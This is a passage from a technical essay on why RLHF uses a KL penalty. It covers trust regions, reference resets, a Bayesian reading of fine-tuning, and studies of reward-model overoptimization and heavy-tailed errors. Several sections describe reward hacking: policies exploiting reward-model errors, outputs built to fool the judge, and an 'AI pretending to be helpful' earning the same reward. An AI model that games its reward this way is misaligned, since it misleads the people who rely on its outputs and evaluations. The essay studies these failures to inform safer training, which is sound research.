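The main objection is that a trust region moves with the policy, while the RLHF reference stays fixed. In the apology example, suppose that each update maximizes the guaranteed gain, which is the surrogate minus four times the squared change in probability. The first update raises the chance of an apology from 10% to 27.5%. The second, using fresh samples from the new policy, raises it to 31.9%, and later updates approach the best possible value, 33.3%. The penalty keeps the same strength throughout, but it restarts from zero in every round, so it doesn't affect where training ends.

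If the same penalty always measures the change from the original 10%, training stops at 20%, and the expected reward is 0.28 instead of 0.33. For someone who only wants reliable updates, the lower reward brings no benefit. Keeping the original reference makes sense only if the reward is not fully trustworthy or there is some other reason to stay near that reference.

A penalty against a fixed reference is also a poor way to limit the size of each update. It depends on total distance from the reference, so it doesn't discourage a large step back toward it, although the estimates would be just as unreliable for that step as for one away from it. Clipping also has shortcomings. Rane and colleagues note that it puts no hard limit on the KL divergence of an update or on the drift that accumulates over many updates. A run can therefore stay within the clipping range in every batch and still end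 up far from where it started.

### Resetting the reference

One can turn the fixed reference into a moving one by degrees: train with coefficient β until the policy reaches its optimum, make that policy the new reference, and train again. In the three-response example, ten such stages at β = 10 led to the β = 1 row. In general, each stage multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so after k stages

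π_k ∝ π_ref · exp(k·r/β) = π_ref · exp(r/(β/k))

which is the policy that a single run with the original reference and coefficient β/k would produce. With a reset after every batch, k grows throughout training, the effective coefficient approaches zero, and only the limit on each step remains. The RLHF penalty and the trust region are thus two ends of one scale, and the frequency of resets sets the position between them.

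If the end point were all that mattered, resetting the reference would be an indirect way to lower β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). A large "gold" reward model replaced human labelers, so they could measure the true reward exactly. They trained a smaller reward model on the gold model's choices, optimized policies against it with a variant of GRPO, and reset the reference every 200 steps.

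Ackermann and colleagues compared two runs of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, one without resets at β = 0.06 and one with resets at β = 0.3. The two have the same optimum after five stages, since 0.3/5 = 0.06. At step 1,200, one stage later, their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. No fixed coefficient without resets matched it. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in stage i, which gives the same optimum as resetting at every stage. This worked better than a constant coefficient but not as well as resets.

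With tuned coefficients, resets raised the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's own summaries from 62% to 78%. They also helped a larger Pythia model and a small Qwen model, but not a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose win rate was 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

The algebra assumes that every stage reaches its exact optimum. Real training doesn't, so the route can affect the result. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this effect to the shape of the reward, arguing that a policy exploiting the reward model often sits on a sharp peak, where a slight change to the response changes the score a lot. If true quality varies smoothly between similar responses, a sharp peak must be an error. For similar responses that differ by at most 0.5 in true reward but by more than 3 in score, their bound implies that such pairs add at least 0.22 nats, multiplied by how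 often the policy produces them, to the reward model's average prediction loss.

During each stage, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. The gradient shrank only after that, and as it did, the policy moved to a flatter region where the reward model's predictions were more accurate. The next stage then started from that region. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which text does not have, so the measurements support this explanation better than the theory does. The explanation is also largely a version of the first rationale, because resets help by leading the policy to where the reward model is reliable.

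Their proposed alternative replaces the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the squared size of the gradient. In practice, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to steer toward flatter regions. They tested this on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the comparisons and judging the results. The table gives win rates against the dataset's responses for Qwen 2.5 models.

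| Method | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty performed best at every model size, while resets did worse than the fixed reference at the two larger sizes. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiment with new reward models, resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty with the most accurate one. They also warn that the gradient penalty could favour a reward-model error that happens to be flat.

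The same table contains evidence against the second rationale. These runs made only one update per batch, so the policy being updated was the one that had generated the responses, and clipping had no effect. A trust region should have been least useful here, yet the penalty toward a fixed reference improved the win rate at every size, by 8.6 points for the largest model. Some of this gain could come from slower training, but Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, which should have reduced the harm from moving too fast.

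### Why OpenAI kept a supervised reference

OpenAI had considered a moving reference five years earlier. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarize novels by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. They ran many cycles of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and running reinforcement learning. A natural approach would have been to start each cycle from the best policy so far and measure the KL penalty from that policy.

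They decided against this because reinforcement learning seemed to "lose entropy in suboptimal ways". At one point their model strongly favoured summaries that began with a character's name and the word "reflects". From then on they started each cycle from the most recent supervised model and also used it as the reference. The reference could therefore change between cycles, but only to another model trained on human-written summaries.

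This fits the β/k result. If every cycle uses the same coefficient and starts from the previous cycle's policy, the effective coefficient keeps falling, and the policy concentrates on a few high-scoring behaviors. Ackermann and colleagues compensated by using larger coefficients with resets (0.2 to 0.4 for the small Pythia model) than without them (0.03 to 0.08), and they ran a limited number of stages. The two findings are compatible if resets are safe only when total tilting stays limited.

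Wu and colleagues had taken their comparisons from the current best policy, so new comparisons alone had not prevented the habit. But they report the observation only briefly, without a controlled experiment, and say that "further investigation is needed". The problem could equally have come from starting training at the previous policy or from measuring the penalty against it.

### Merging the two limits or separating them

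Two lines of work from 2026 accept that the reference and the sampling policy do different jobs and draw opposite conclusions. He and colleagues merge the limits. They argue that standard PPO keeps each update close to both policies at once, and that fewer and fewer policies qualify as the sampling policy moves away from the reference. They replace the two limits with a weighted sum of KL penalties:

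β · [α · KL(π‖π_ref) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π_t)]

where π_t is the sampling policy and α is between 0 and 1. Since a weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product of powers, this equals a single penalty, up to a constant, measured from a policy proportional to π_ref^α · π_t^(1−α). That policy lies between the two and moves as training proceeds.

If every round reaches its optimum, each round keeps a fraction 1 − α of the accumulated tilt and adds r/β. The tilt therefore converges to r/(αβ), the optimum of an ordinary run with coefficient αβ. The moving part of the penalty only slows the approach to this endpoint, which is determined by the fixed part. With β = 10 and α = 0.1, the three-response example would end at the β = 1 row of its table, but only after many rounds.

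On a test of helpfulness judged by a large Qwen model, standard PPO beat its starting model 80.9% of the time. PPO with the merged penalty won 88.4% of the time without clipping and 90.4% with it, so the second KL term could largely replace clipping. Part of the gain could come from the smaller effective coefficient. The better evidence from He and colleagues is that the merged versions also earned more reward at the same divergence from the reference.

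Qi and colleagues limit updates without including a fixed reference in the objective, and argue that PPO measures badly how far an update moves the policy. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio of new to old probability is 100, and PPO clips the update although little probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range although 19 percentage points have moved. Their algorithm, DPPO, stops an update only when the token's probability has moved too far in absolute terms and the update would move it further. DPPO trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model more stably than GRPO and achieved better results on competition mathematics.

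DPPO ignores a token once it is outside the limit. In a follow-up, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replace this cut-off with a smooth penalty on the squared change in probability, which pulls such tokens back. They found that ordinary KL penalties can do worse in this role because their gradients depend on probability ratios, which brings back the problem with clipping. If the RLHF penalty were mainly meant to limit updates, KL divergence would therefore be a questionable way to measure them, even aside from the choice of reference.

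### What should set the strength of the limit

Under this rationale, developers should limit how far each update can move the policy from the sampling policy. A fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence is an awkward substitute for that limit because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling their penalty with the size of each token's advantage, so the optimal change in a token's probability is the same whether its advantage is 0.1 or 10.

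How far each update should move the policy depends on how stale the samples are and how large the optimizer's steps are. The limit should be tighter when there are more updates per batch, or when there is a larger mismatch between the program that generates the samples and the one that trains the policy. With fresh samples and a low learning rate, an explicit limit may hardly matter. The reward model's accuracy doesn't affect the choice of limit unless developers retrain that model during the run and need time to do so.

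Therefore, when the reward is exact, neither of the first two rationales justifies a penalty toward the fixed reference, but the second still justifies limiting each update, as several recent recipes for training on checkable rewards do.

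## Third rationale: fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Under the first two rationales, the penalty is a safeguard that a developer with an exact reward and careful updates could drop. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the penalty as part of the goal. They argue that RLHF should start from a belief about which texts are likely and update it on evidence about which texts people want. The penalty keeps the starting belief in the calculation.

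### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a set of probabilities. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The new probabilities are the posterior. The tilted distribution, π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

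A likelihood has to be a probability, so Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive, which keeps exp(r) between 0 and 1. Any reward with a maximum can meet this condition, because subtracting that maximum from every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. They then define a yes-or-no event, "optimality", that has probability exp(r(y)) for response y. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the tilted distribution at β = 1 is the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

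In the three-response example, the rewards of A, B and C were 0, 1 and 3. Subtracting 3 makes them −3, −2 and 0, so the responses pass with probability 0.05, 0.14 and 1. The reference policy generates C only 5% of the time, and about 12% of its responses pass. Of those, 29% are A, 29% are B and 42% are C, which matches the β = 1 row of the earlier table. A developer could therefore produce this distribution without training, by sampling from the reference policy and keeping each response with the probability above.

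### How maximizing the objective becomes inference

The 12% in the example is Z, the overall probability that a reference response passes. For real text, nobody can add up the terms of Z over all possible responses. Variational inference replaces such a sum with an optimization: one picks an adjustable distribution π and uses it to raise a lower bound on log Z. Korbak and colleagues derive the bound from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

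log Z = log Σ_y π(y) · [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)) / π(y)] ≥ Σ_y π(y) · log[π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)) / π(y)] = E[r(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref)

The right-hand side is the penalized objective with β = 1. For any other β, the objective comes from replacing r with r/β and multiplying the bound by β. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖q), where q is the posterior, so raising the objective is equivalent to moving π closer to the posterior. The penalty, by contrast, measures π's distance from the prior.

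| Policy | Expected reward (after subtracting 3) | KL from prior | Objective | KL from posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.60 | 0 | −2.60 | 0.47 |
| Posterior | −1.45 | 0.68 | −2.13 | 0 |
| Always C | 0 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0.86 |

The policy that always writes C has the highest possible reward, but it is further from the posterior than the untrained model is, so by this standard optimizing that far is worse than not optimizing at all.

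The derivation belongs to the control-as-inference framework, which Korbak and colleagues take from a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine. The framework treats choosing good actions as inferring what an agent probably did, assuming it behaved optimally. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), traces this approach to Todorov (2007) and Kappen and colleagues (2012), and counts KL control among its results. Jaques and colleagues took their penalty from KL control in 2017, so the Bayesian interpretation is closer to the penalty's origins than its publication date suggests.

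The thesis also notes that a uniform prior turns the KL penalty into a plain entropy bonus. This helps explain why Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish when they tried such a bonus. If every string of tokens is equally likely under the prior, nearly all the probability starts on gibberish, and a sentiment classifier that scores some of it highly won't remove it.

### Collapse under a perfect reward

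Korbak and colleagues' main argument for a prior is that without one, the distribution collapses completely: the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They argue that better rewards or better exploration would not prevent this. Even a policy that had tried every possible text, with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, would end up repeating one text. They think nobody would want that from a language model, even if the text really were the best one.

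This is hard to dispute for a model that writes stories without a prompt. It is less clear for a model that answers questions, since the best policy then has one response per prompt, and a user who asks for a summary may only want the best one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and give two reasons to keep the whole distribution. The first is that a model's probabilities can show how uncertain it is, which matters when mistakes have serious consequences. The second is that the single most probable output is often poor, and methods that use many samples do better. For example, a question-answering system can sample several chains of reasoning and return the most common answer.

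The first reason is stronger. The second concerns a model's most probable output, which is not necessarily the one with the highest reward. If the reward were perfect, the highest-reward response would be good by definition.

The evidence they cite for collapse also comes from imperfect rewards. They list loss of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and several other tasks, but a perfect reward would presumably be lower for disfluent text. A cleaner case comes from Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021), who gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Although countless sentences earn the full reward, the model converged on a narrow policy that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

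In this case, the objective alone can't explain the loss of variety. Every policy that always mentions Paris is optimal, including one that writes the same varied sentences about Paris as the original model, but training reached a different one. A very small KL penalty would favor the varied policy, because it has the lowest divergence from the reference among all policies with full reward. A prior is therefore useful even to a developer who wants as much reward as possible, since it provides a way to choose between policies that earn equal reward.

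### Choosing a target and approximating it

If fine-tuning is Bayesian inference, developers have two separate decisions: what distribution they want and how to sample from it. Korbak and colleagues call these modelling and inference. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define the target distribution. To stop a chatbot from cursing, developers could instead give texts with curses a likelihood of 0 and all others a likelihood of 1. The clean texts would keep their relative probabilities, so the chatbot would otherwise talk as before.

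Several methods can approximate the same target. RLHF trains a new model toward it. Rejection sampling leaves the model unchanged and discards bad outputs, while other decoding methods adjust the token probabilities during generation. Separating the target from the method used to approximate it helps explain bad results. Either the target was wrong, in which case a better optimizer makes things worse, or the target was fine and the policy never got close to it.

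*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) uses this freedom to improve agents built on commercial models whose parameters the researchers cannot change. The method runs several copies of an agent on a task in parallel. A small separate model, trained on earlier attempts, predicts how much more reward each copy will collect. At certain steps, the method drops unpromising copies and duplicates promising ones. With enough copies, the surviving attempts approximate samples from the tilted distribution. The method beat prompting on web shopping, science experiments and a crafting game. With enough computation at test time, it also beat open models trained directly with GRPO.

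Hwang and colleagues, however, set β to 1 when training the small model and adjust it afterwards by tuning the sampling temperature. They also often need only one final attempt, so they keep the one with the highest reward. This is a sensible way to complete a task, but the result is no longer a sample from the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They point to generative distributional control, which also fits a policy π to a target distribution q built from a prior and constraints, but minimizes KL(q‖π) instead of KL(π‖q). This objective averages over the target's responses instead of the policy's, so minimizing it is not equivalent to maximizing any reward. The method performed about as well as RLHF. They argue that matching a target distribution must be what makes RLHF succeed, because it works without reinforcement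 learning, while reinforcement learning without a target distribution degenerates.

The comparison shows that staying close to a good language model matters more than using reinforcement learning, but it can't show that the Bayesian reason for staying close is the right one. The first rationale predicts the same result, because generative distributional control would also keep a policy in the region where a reward model is reliable.

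### What β means

In the first rationale β is a degree of caution, but here it sets the weight of the evidence relative to the prior. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the update is infinite with no penalty, so the reward counts as absolute truth, while a strong penalty makes the update modest.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a labeler prefers y to a fixed alternative y₀ are exp(r(y) − r(y₀)), so exp(r(y)) is proportional to those odds. Setting β = 1 therefore multiplies the policy's odds of C over A by the odds that a labeler prefers C to A, which are about 20 to 1.

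Suppose exactly one of A and C is the right response, and labelers pick the right one 95% of the time. The reference policy gives the odds before any votes. One vote for C multiplies those odds by about 20, the same factor as setting β = 1. Setting β = 1/K raises the factor to the power K, as if K labelers had voted independently and all chosen C. At β = 0.1, the odds for C are about 760 billion to one, although the reward model predicts only that 95% of labelers will prefer it. If the rewards in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments were on this scale, the coefficients of 0.03 to 0.08 they used without resets would be equivalent to counting every comparison between 12 and 33 times.

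Whether that is a mistake depends on why labelers disagree. If the 5% who prefer A were careless, a panel could be more certain than one person, and counting the vote several times imitates a panel. But if the 5% have different tastes, and the reference policy gives A and C equal probability, the policy trained with β = 1 matches the labelers by producing C 95% of the time and A 5% of the time. With β = 0.1, it almost never produces A. Reward models learn only from the recorded choices, which usually don't show whether labelers disagreed because of carelessness or taste.

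### Whether a tuned posterior is still Bayesian

Korbak and colleagues set β = 1 in their proof and remark that any other value can be absorbed into the reward. The mathematics is correct, but by the same reasoning, any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy is the posterior for some likelihood, namely one proportional to π(y)/π_ref(y). Calling a policy a posterior therefore rules out almost nothing unless one can say where the likelihood came from.

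Statisticians sometimes raise a likelihood to a power other than 1 and call the resulting posterior tempered. A power below 1, which corresponds to β above 1, discounts evidence that is less informative than it looks. This would make sense if the reward model were overconfident. Suppose it predicts 95% agreement on pairs where only 80% of labelers agree. It then scores the preferred response about 3 points higher when the gap should be about 1.4, and a β of about 2.1 corrects this. A developer can measure the overconfidence before reinforcement learning begins, using comparisons held back from training. Powers above 1, which correspond to β below 1, need some other justification, such as the imagined panel.

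Even a perfectly calibrated reward model doesn't fully determine the likelihood, which also depends on the event being conditioned on. Conditioning on a response beating A in one comparison would multiply the odds of C over A by only 1.9, since C would win 95% of the time and another copy of A 50%. The factor of 20 corresponds to a different event, which is being picked by a labeler who sees a huge number of reference responses at once and chooses one with probability proportional to exp(r). This selection rule extends the Bradley–Terry rule from two options to many, and the picks would follow the tilted distribution at β = 1.

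Choosing β is compatible with Bayesian inference when β describes how the evidence arose. The Bayesian label is harder to defend when a developer trains policies with five values of β and keeps the policy with the best win rate. This may well produce the best model, but the developer has chosen the likelihood based on the posterior it produces.

### The dispute over randomness and web text

Korbak and colleagues also published their argument as a forum post, where some readers rejected the premise that a good policy should stay random. One critic argued that a model should usually give the output it believes is best. Randomness helps when sampling many answers from a model that cannot remember its earlier attempts, but the reward should then be for solving the problem given that those attempts failed, which already favours variety. Developers who want ten different samples should reward diversity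 directly, since there is no particular reason why staying close to web text would provide it. On this view, the KL penalty is a stopgap until people can specify what they want. Meanwhile, it helps with exploration and keeps the policy from changing faster than the reward model can be updated.

Another reader made a similar point by comparing two tasks. A weather forecast should spread probability over several outcomes because the weather is uncertain, but when the task is to find the shortest path through a maze, one exact answer is better than a spread over the best few paths.

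The replies took two lines. One was that people may never be able to give good feedback on instructions as hard as "say what is true". If so, the original distribution will always be needed as protection against bad feedback. Korbak develops this in the thesis, arguing that nobody can be certain of having the right reward function, while human text contains a lot of implicit information about human preferences. Keeping a model close to human text could keep its behaviour understandable to people and rule out actions that no human would consider. It also means the reward model only has to represent how ordinary text should change.

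This is essentially the first rationale in Bayesian terms. It supports the penalty only if the reward is fallible, so it doesn't answer critics who expect rewards to improve. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) also challenges how much safety such a prior can provide, proving that when the reference policy is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy, a KL constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. A predictor that is uncertain what the trusted person would do must assign some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand, always taking that action adds only 6.9 nats of KL divergence.

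The other reply was that one may want a predictor in the first place, to get accurate predictions about the world. The original distribution is then the valuable part, and feedback only selects which of its predictions to read off, so even a perfect reward would not justify dropping the prior. By the end of the discussion, the participants nearly agreed that their difference was about what a language model is for. Closeness to human text has value of its own if the model is meant to be a store of knowledge that people consult, but it is only a means to an end if the model is a step toward an agent that acts in the world.

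### Fine-tuning as a condition on a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues develop the second reply at length. They suggest that a pre-trained language model is best understood as a predictor of what text would turn up in its training data, much as another model might predict what a camera will show. Given a prompt, the predictor takes those words to have appeared and predicts what came next. RLHF could impose conditions that are hard to write as a prompt, such as "some text that satisfies these criteria". The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is their name for the idea that RLHF does produce a predictor conditioned in this way.

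Hubinger and colleagues care whether RLHF produces a conditioned predictor or an agent that pursues reward because the difference affects safety. With a conditioned predictor, developers can look for a condition that leads to safe text, such as the work of a careful human researcher. With an agent that pursues reward, changing the condition may not change what it pursues. Hubinger and colleagues find the conditioning hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. The model already contains machinery for predicting people who pursue goals, and training might keep that machinery while discarding the prediction around it. Or the condition might be so complicated that training more easily finds an agent that has a simple goal and works out for itself how to earn reward. They expect a KL penalty to help in the first case, because it requires the model to remain capable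 of general prediction.

Korbak separates this hypothesis from his own theorem that the optimum of the penalized objective is a conditioned model. The hypothesis is the stronger claim that policies trained in practice behave like conditioned models.

The hypothesis also doesn't specify which condition a reward imposes. Rewarding helpfulness might mean conditioning on "this is a very helpful AI", but "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" would get the same reward. Rewarding images for beauty could select for a more beautiful world or for whatever flatters the rater. Hubinger and colleagues contrast these cases with a reward of 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't, where maximizing the reward means conditioning on a cat being in the picture.

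The cat reward matches that condition only as β approaches zero. At β = 1, the odds of a picture having a cat rise only by a factor of 2.7, so if 10% of the original pictures had cats, 23% of the new ones would. Full conditioning requires the reward to be a log-probability, which is 0 for a picture with a cat and minus infinity for one without. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking people how likely it is that an output has the desired property, and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. If that is impossible, they suggest at least using a bounded reward, because it limits the size of the update. If the best and worst rewards differ by R, the odds between two responses can change by at most a factor of exp(R/β).

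This recommendation gives high scores less influence than a Bradley–Terry reward does. If people judge two responses to be 90% and 99% likely to be helpful, the log-probability reward multiplies the second's likelihood relative to the first by 1.1, while a reward equal to the log-odds would multiply it by 11. Hubinger and colleagues want a penalty partly because, past some point, more reward only means that the judge is more confident, and pursuing it encourages outputs designed to fool the judge.

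Korbak and colleagues take mode collapse in real RLHF models as a sign that training has not reached the posterior, which should keep the prior's variety wherever the reward permits. A likely cause is the direction of the divergence. A policy that never writes B, but otherwise follows the β = 1 posterior, has a KL(π‖q) of only 0.34 nats, whereas KL(q‖π), the direction used in pre-training, would be infinite. So RLHF penalizes a policy much more heavily for writing what the target excludes than for leaving out what the target includes. Hubinger and colleagues are less troubled by mode collapse. They point out that a pre-trained model spreads its probability so widely that it sometimes writes things no human would, and that some narrowing might make it a safer predictor of humans.

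### What the rationale implies for training

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view "currently offers limited guidance" on choices such as hyperparameters. They add that it does not yet explain why reward grows roughly with √KL during training, as Bai and colleagues found. The tilted distribution itself follows that law close to the reference policy, so this gap is smaller than they suggest. The limited guidance on hyperparameters is more awkward for a theory of the penalty, because β is the main thing a developer has to choose.

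Taken literally, though, this rationale requires β to be set before training from the scale of the reward, regardless of how the policy turns out. For a calibrated Bradley–Terry reward, β should be 1 if each comparison is to count once. A more accurate reward model is no reason to lower β, whereas under the first rationale the best coefficient falls as the reward model's errors shrink. Nor should β vary between prompts if the reward is equally well calibrated on all of them. A controller that adjusts β to hit a target divergence, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, is hard to justify under this rationale, because it gives the evidence less weight whenever the policy has moved further than planned.

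An exact check is the exception, and it pushes β toward zero. If a program can verify with certainty whether an answer is correct, wrong answers have a likelihood of 0, and the posterior is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. When the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the KL divergence of the posterior from the reference policy is log(10), or about 2.3 nats. The prior then affects only which correct answer the model gives.

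The reference policy should stay fixed while the evidence is unchanged, because resetting it to the current policy and training again on the same reward model multiplies in the same likelihood twice. It can change when there is new evidence. Korbak describes alignment as a continual process in which each posterior becomes the prior for the next stage, from pre-training through supervised fine-tuning to RLHF and whatever follows. If developers retrain the reward model between stages, each stage should therefore start from the original prior when the reward model is trained on all the comparisons so far, and from the latest policy when it is trained only on the new ones.

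Finally, the Bayesian rationale implies that training should continue until it converges, because the posterior is the only correct answer and a policy partway there reflects an unknown part of the evidence. Under the first rationale, stopping early gives a smaller divergence, which may work as well as using a larger coefficient.

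## Does a small KL divergence keep the reward model reliable?

If the first rationale is right, true reward should rise as the policy first moves away from the reference, then fall once the policy leaves the range where the reward model is reliable. A developer could keep the policy within that range by using a KL penalty or by stopping training in time. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested both the prediction and the penalty.

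### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and his co-authors replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model, an approach Ackermann and colleagues also used later. They used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the results. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and scored its responses with the gold model.

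They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 1,000 is about 6 nats away. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed two curves:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b·d)

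PPO: gain = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a measures how much optimization helps at first, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats, where n is 60,000. The PPO curve cannot be right very close to the reference policy, because its slope there is infinite.

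Under the first curve, the gain falls to zero at four times the divergence where it peaks, and under the second, at 7.4 times. For PPO, the same value of a fitted proxies of every size, but b was smaller for larger proxies. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so it is very sensitive to b. If a/b increases from 3 to 4, the divergence at the peak becomes 7.4 times as large. A divergence that is safe with one reward model may therefore be far too large for another.

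These results fit the first rationale. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also far more before it overoptimized, meaning that the proxy score rose while the gold reward fell. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is not an adequate way to compare how strongly different methods have optimized. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither score, which increases KL without increasing reward, and a small but well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot while adding very little KL.

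### A penalty that worked like early stopping

The researchers tested the penalty by training policies with several coefficients against a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters. At a given divergence from the reference, the gold reward was the same for every coefficient, including zero. A larger coefficient only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping an unpenalized run early.

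The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. The algebra predicts this, because no other policy with the same divergence scores higher than the tilted distribution. But the gold reward did not measurably improve, so the extra score seems to have been entirely error. This result counts more against the penalty than against the rationale for it. Within one training method, divergence predicted gold reward well, which is a good reason to limit divergence, but the penalty did so no better than stopping training at the right time.

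Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO. PPO's implicit penalty, which limits movement away from a recent policy, also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on movement away from the initial policy, and they do not know why. Because the gold model stands in for people, the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

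Later experiments have found more benefit from the penalty. In Ackermann and colleagues' comparison with gradient regularization, it improved the win rate even though every run stopped early. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also used a gold reward model and a smaller proxy. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The penalty prevented a collapse, but this comparison doesn't show that it beats early stopping, because the unpenalized runs continued well past their best point. The equivalence that Gao and colleagues found probably depends on the setup.

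### Large errors at a small divergence

The first rationale relied on the fact that, at a KL divergence of 3 nats, a policy can use a trick in every response only if the trick appears in at least 5% of reference responses. But at the same 3 nats, a policy can use a trick found in only one in 22,000 reference responses in more than a third of its own. If the reward model overrates that trick enough, this can greatly raise the policy's average reward.

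*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can reach any average score at any KL divergence above zero, however small, if the scores of reference responses have a heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the probability of scoring above a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises.

The construction is short. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t. Leave everything else in its original proportions. The average score increases by about c or more, since the policy now earns at least t with probability c/t. The cost is roughly

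KL ≈ (c/t) · log[(c/t) / P_ref(score > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. The table shows the divergence needed to raise the average score by at least 10 points. In the power-law column, the share of reference responses scoring above t is 1/t³. The other columns use a standard exponential and a standard normal distribution.

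| Threshold t | Probability of scoring above t | KL, power law (nats) | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | about 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 | about 500,000 |

In the bottom row of the power-law column, the policy behaves exactly like the reference 99.99% of the time. If the very high scores are all errors, users gain nothing from training, even though the score has risen sharply and the divergence is close to zero. No value of the coefficient β prevents this, because Z, the sum that normalizes the tilted distribution, is always infinite. A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its scores have a maximum, but that maximum could be high enough to cause the same problem.

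If the error instead has light tails and is independent of the true reward among reference responses, the tilting factor exp((r* + e)/β) splits into exp(r*/β) and exp(e/β). The true reward then has the same distribution as under a perfect reward model with the same β. The error adds some KL divergence but does no other harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided it has no maximum. In that case, a KL penalty only limits how much the true reward improves.

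Gao and colleagues' gold reward fell, so at least one of these assumptions must fail in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect independence, and one of their examples shows that average quality can fall even if only the spread of the reward model's noise depends on quality. Quality in this example is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores responses exactly if their quality is more than one point from average, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model has no bias. Choosing responses that score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Choosing those that score above 3 gives only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre responses with large positive noise.

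Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that would maximize the larger model's score. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

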